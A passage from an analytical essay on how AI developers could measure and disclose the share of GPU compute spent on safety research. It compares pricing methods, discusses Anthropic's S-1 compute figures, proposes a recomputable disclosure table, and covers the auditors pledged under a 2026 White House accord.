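Suppose the developer values every used GPU-hour at the same price, *p*. Safety work is then worth 0.75 million × *p*, and all work is worth 5.1 million × *p*. The price cancels:

(0.75 million × *p*) / (5.1 million × *p*) = 0.75 / 5.1 = 14.7%.

This is safety's share of the hours, and it is the same whether *p* is ten cents or $20. The price affects the share only if gap-filling hours are priced differently from reserved ones, or if the denominator includes the cost of unused capacity. The second case explains the 12.6% in the table. Practical-capacity costing charges every job $2.10 an hour, but the $12.51 million also includes $1.8 million for unused hours. Without that $1.8 million, the share is 1.575 / 10.71, or 14.7% again.

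The effect of unequal prices is also easy to work out. Let *r* be the price of a gap-filling hour divided by the price of a reserved one. Safety's share of the value of all used hours is

(0.15 + 0.6*r*) / (4.5 + 0.6*r*).

The share is 3.3% if gap-filling hours are free (*r* = 0) and 14.7% if they cost the same as reserved hours (*r* = 1). An hour that the scheduler may interrupt is rarely worth more than a guaranteed one, so any reasonable pair of prices gives a share between these figures, as long as the developer uses the same prices in the numerator and denominator and leaves out unused capacity.

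Both limits of the range can be calculated without knowing any price. They are safety jobs' share of reserved hours, 3.3%, and their share of all used hours, 14.7%.

The range is wide here because safety work made up all of the gap-filling hours but only a thirtieth of the reserved ones. If it had made up 10% of each, the share would have been 10% at every price. A developer that opens its gaps equally to all teams can therefore raise or lower its reported share much less by choosing a different price.

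Managers decide what the displaced work was worth when they set shadow prices, so generous valuations can inflate the dollar figure a company announces. Consistent prices also keep those valuations from changing the share much. If managers value a reserved hour at $20 instead of $5, the safety total rises from $0.81 million to $3.06 million, but the value of everything else rises too, and the share falls slightly, from 3.6% to 3.4%.

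### Mismatched totals

That protection disappears if the developer values safety work and the total on different bases. At the invented list price from earlier, one GPU produces $18 worth of text an hour, which makes the cluster's safety work worth $13.5 million, or 108% of the company's total spending on the cluster.

A share of 108% is obviously wrong, but the same mistake is harder to spot when the safety program is small. A team that used 1% of the hours would appear to account for 7.3% of the spending.

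Hours can be mismatched too. A developer might count safety jobs from the scheduler's log, which includes the gaps, but take the total from teams' reserved quotas. In the example, it would divide 0.75 million by 4.5 million and report 16.7%, which is higher than any figure that counts both the same way.

A reader could easily make this kind of mistake with Anthropic's published figures. In October, the company filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock market listing. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that the $8.945 billion covers the first half of the year. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that most of it went to research and development and an estimated less than a third went to serving customers.

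Anthropic separately estimated that safety used 6% of its research and development compute in one week of July. Applying that share to the whole $8.945 billion bill gives $537 million, which overstates the amount spent on safety. Assuming research and development took two-thirds of the bill, safety would account for $358 million over a half-year at the July rate, or 4% of the bill.

Even the $358 million estimate rests on the assumption that an hour of safety work cost as much as any other research hour. If four-fifths of the safety hours had been gap-filling, as in the example cluster, and each had cost 1/21 as much as a reserved hour (a ratio of $0.10 to $2.10), the total would be about $85 million. A split between research and customers can't show whether safety hours cost less than other research hours, because it counts safety and capability experiments together as research.

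According to the prospectus's cover, Anthropic must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of other people it affects and against a public benefit, the responsible development of advanced AI. The cover gives no amount of money or computing for that purpose. Mowshowitz (2026), a writer on AI, concludes in a close reading of the prospectus, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, that the company is "downplaying their willingness to pay real costs for safety". To test that conclusion, investors would need to know what Anthropic gave up for safety, which safety's share of the computing bill does not measure.

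### Two developers with the same cluster

The choice of price can reverse how two developers rank. Suppose developer A runs the example cluster as described. Developer B has an identical cluster and runs nothing in the gaps, but gives its safety teams 0.5 million of its 4.5 million reserved GPU-hours.

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Safety GPU-hours | 0.75 million | 0.5 million |
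| Share of all used hours | 14.7% | 11.1% |
| Share of spending, all jobs at practical-capacity cost | 12.6% | 8.4% |
| Share of spending, gap-filling jobs at marginal cost | 3.0% | 8.4% |
| Value of the hours given up, at shadow prices | $0.81 million | $2.5 million |
| Share of value, at shadow prices | 3.6% | 11.1% |

Each company could truthfully claim to do more for safety than the other, because A's researchers received 50% more hours than B's, while B gave up about three times as much as A to provide its hours.

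The shadow price of each hour is the right measure of how much a developer sacrificed. For gaps that pass the displacement, planning and disposal tests, the shadow price is the marginal cost. This measure suits an investor or a regulator trying to judge whether a company would put safety ahead of a product when the two conflict.

Hours, or dollars at a single rate for all hours, are the right measure of how much computing safety researchers had. If interruptions wasted a tenth of A's gap-filling time, its researchers had 0.69 million useful GPU-hours, still well above B's 0.5 million. The practical-capacity rate converts those hours into dollars consistent with the company's accounts. The interruptible price is better for estimating what an outside group would pay for similar computing, because it reflects the lack of guaranteed access.

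Comparing developers is harder because dollar figures also vary with what each company pays for chips and electricity. Safety's share of used hours avoids that problem, and the companies would not have to agree on a price, because a single price applied to every hour cancels out. They would still need to convert hours on different chips to a common unit. But A ranks first by total hours, while B ranks first by reserved hours (11.1% against 3.3%), so a fair comparison needs both.

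### What each price rewards

A company that wants to report a high safety share will look for the cheapest way to raise it, which under average cost is to run safety experiments in leftover time. The example developer would report 2.5% before its gap-filling experiments. Suppose it has promised to spend 20% of its computing costs on safety, a dollar version of OpenAI's pledge. It could report 20% by running about 1.05 million GPU-hours of gap-filling jobs, which would add only $105,000 to the month's bills.

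To reach 20% with reserved machines, the company would have to move about 1.04 million GPU-hours from other teams. At $5.00 each, that would cost it at least $5.2 million of other work, roughly 50 times as much as the other route, for the same reported safety share.

The extra hours might not produce much research either, since halving an evaluation's margin of error takes four times as many prompts. If the developer filled every remaining gap this way, safety would reach 27.5% of both its costs and its hours, so reporting hours instead of dollars does not remove the incentive.

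Pricing at marginal cost removes most of this incentive but makes large safety programs look small. If safety experiments filled every gap, the developer would report a safety share of 3.7%, even though safety teams were using more than a quarter of the cluster. The reported share would also leave out the cost of any GPUs that managers had bought for those experiments.

Pricing at marginal cost can also reward waste. Suppose the developer moves 0.1 million GPU-hours of evaluations from the gaps to reserved machines and cancels other work to make room. It gets no additional safety results and loses $0.5 million worth of other work, but its reported share rises from 3.0% to 4.6%. A developer that sensibly runs as many evaluations as possible in the gaps therefore looks less committed to safety.

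A developer using the interruptible price can choose which supplier's price to apply. At June prices for an H200, the example cluster's safety share would be 13.9% with AWS's rate and 28.2% with Google Cloud's. Choosing the source of the price before the month begins, and keeping it for several years, would remove most of this freedom.

A minimum safety share is probably safest if it counts only reserved hours, with gap-filling hours reported alongside. The developer could then meet the minimum only by giving safety teams machines that other teams wanted, and would still get public credit for using idle capacity well. The rule would need to define "reserved" strictly, because otherwise a developer could label safety jobs as reserved and keep evicting them.

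### A disclosure that readers could recompute

No single percentage can serve all these purposes, but a short table could let readers calculate the one they need. For the example cluster, a developer that uses the interruptible price might publish this:

| Item | Entry for the month |
|---|---|
| Reserved GPU-hours, safety work | 0.15 million |
| Reserved GPU-hours, all work | 4.5 million |
| Gap-filling GPU-hours, safety work | 0.6 million |
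| Gap-filling GPU-hours, all work | 0.6 million |
| Gap-filling safety hours lost to eviction | 0.06 million |
| Unused practical capacity | 0.9 million GPU-hours |
| Rates charged | $2.10 reserved, $1.50 gap-filling |
| Running cost | $0.10 per GPU-hour |
| Denominator | $12.51 million, all spending on the cluster, including $2.16 million that the charges to jobs do not cover |
| Reserved GPU-hours that safety teams requested | 188,400 |
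| Reserved GPU-hours refused | 38,400 |
| Reported safety share | 9.7% |

Readers who think the gaps were free can replace $1.50 with $0.10 and get a safety share of 3.0%. Readers who care about hours can divide 0.75 million by 5.1 million. Those who suspect the share rose only because the company filled idle machines can compare the unused capacity with the previous month's.

Refused requests have their own row because the scheduler's logs can omit them. In this month, safety teams received about 80% of the reserved time they asked for. This figure is imperfect because teams may ask for more than they need or stop asking after a few refusals.

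Companies may object that GPU-hours reveal the size of their clusters to competitors. They could publish percentages instead. Safety took 3.3% of reserved hours and 100% of gap-filling hours, and gap-filling jobs made up 11.8% of all used hours. A reader can recover the overall share from these:

88.2% × 3.3% + 11.8% × 100% = 14.7%.

With the ratio between the two rates and the unused percentage of capacity as well, readers could do most of the other calculations. For a company with a scheduler like Runway's, the main extra work would be labeling each job as safety or something else. People could dispute those labels whichever price the company used.

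Readers still could not calculate shadow prices from the table, because those depend on which jobs were waiting and what they were worth. An auditor with the queue logs could estimate how many hours of other work the safety jobs displaced and publish that number without revealing what the work was.

### The auditors due under the White House accord

Six large AI companies have promised to hire outside auditors, but for a different job, which is to assess the companies' internal controls. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which they signed on September 29, 2026, sets out four layers of oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Companies should have internal controls that monitor what their models can do and whether the models behave as intended. An internal team should check the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator should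 assess whether they work, and an independent board committee should oversee all of this.

*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (The Jerusalem Post) quotes the White House as saying that each company will hire an auditor by December 31, 2026 "to monitor model safety". Minimum internal standards for the controls are due a month later. Neither Mascellino nor The Jerusalem Post mentions spending or compute. The commitments are voluntary, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

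An auditor could therefore find that a company's controls work without examining how much computing its safety research received. The two subjects overlap in one case, when a company runs its safety evaluations on preemptible GPUs. An auditor then has good reason to ask how many evaluations the scheduler interrupted and whether they finished before the model's release. The answers would come from the same eviction records that the disclosure needs.

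The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices for AI safety, according to Mascellino. They could agree at those meetings on a common unit for computing and a definition of reserved time. The board committees, which are to receive the auditors' reports, could also ask for the refused requests, including those for unannounced models.
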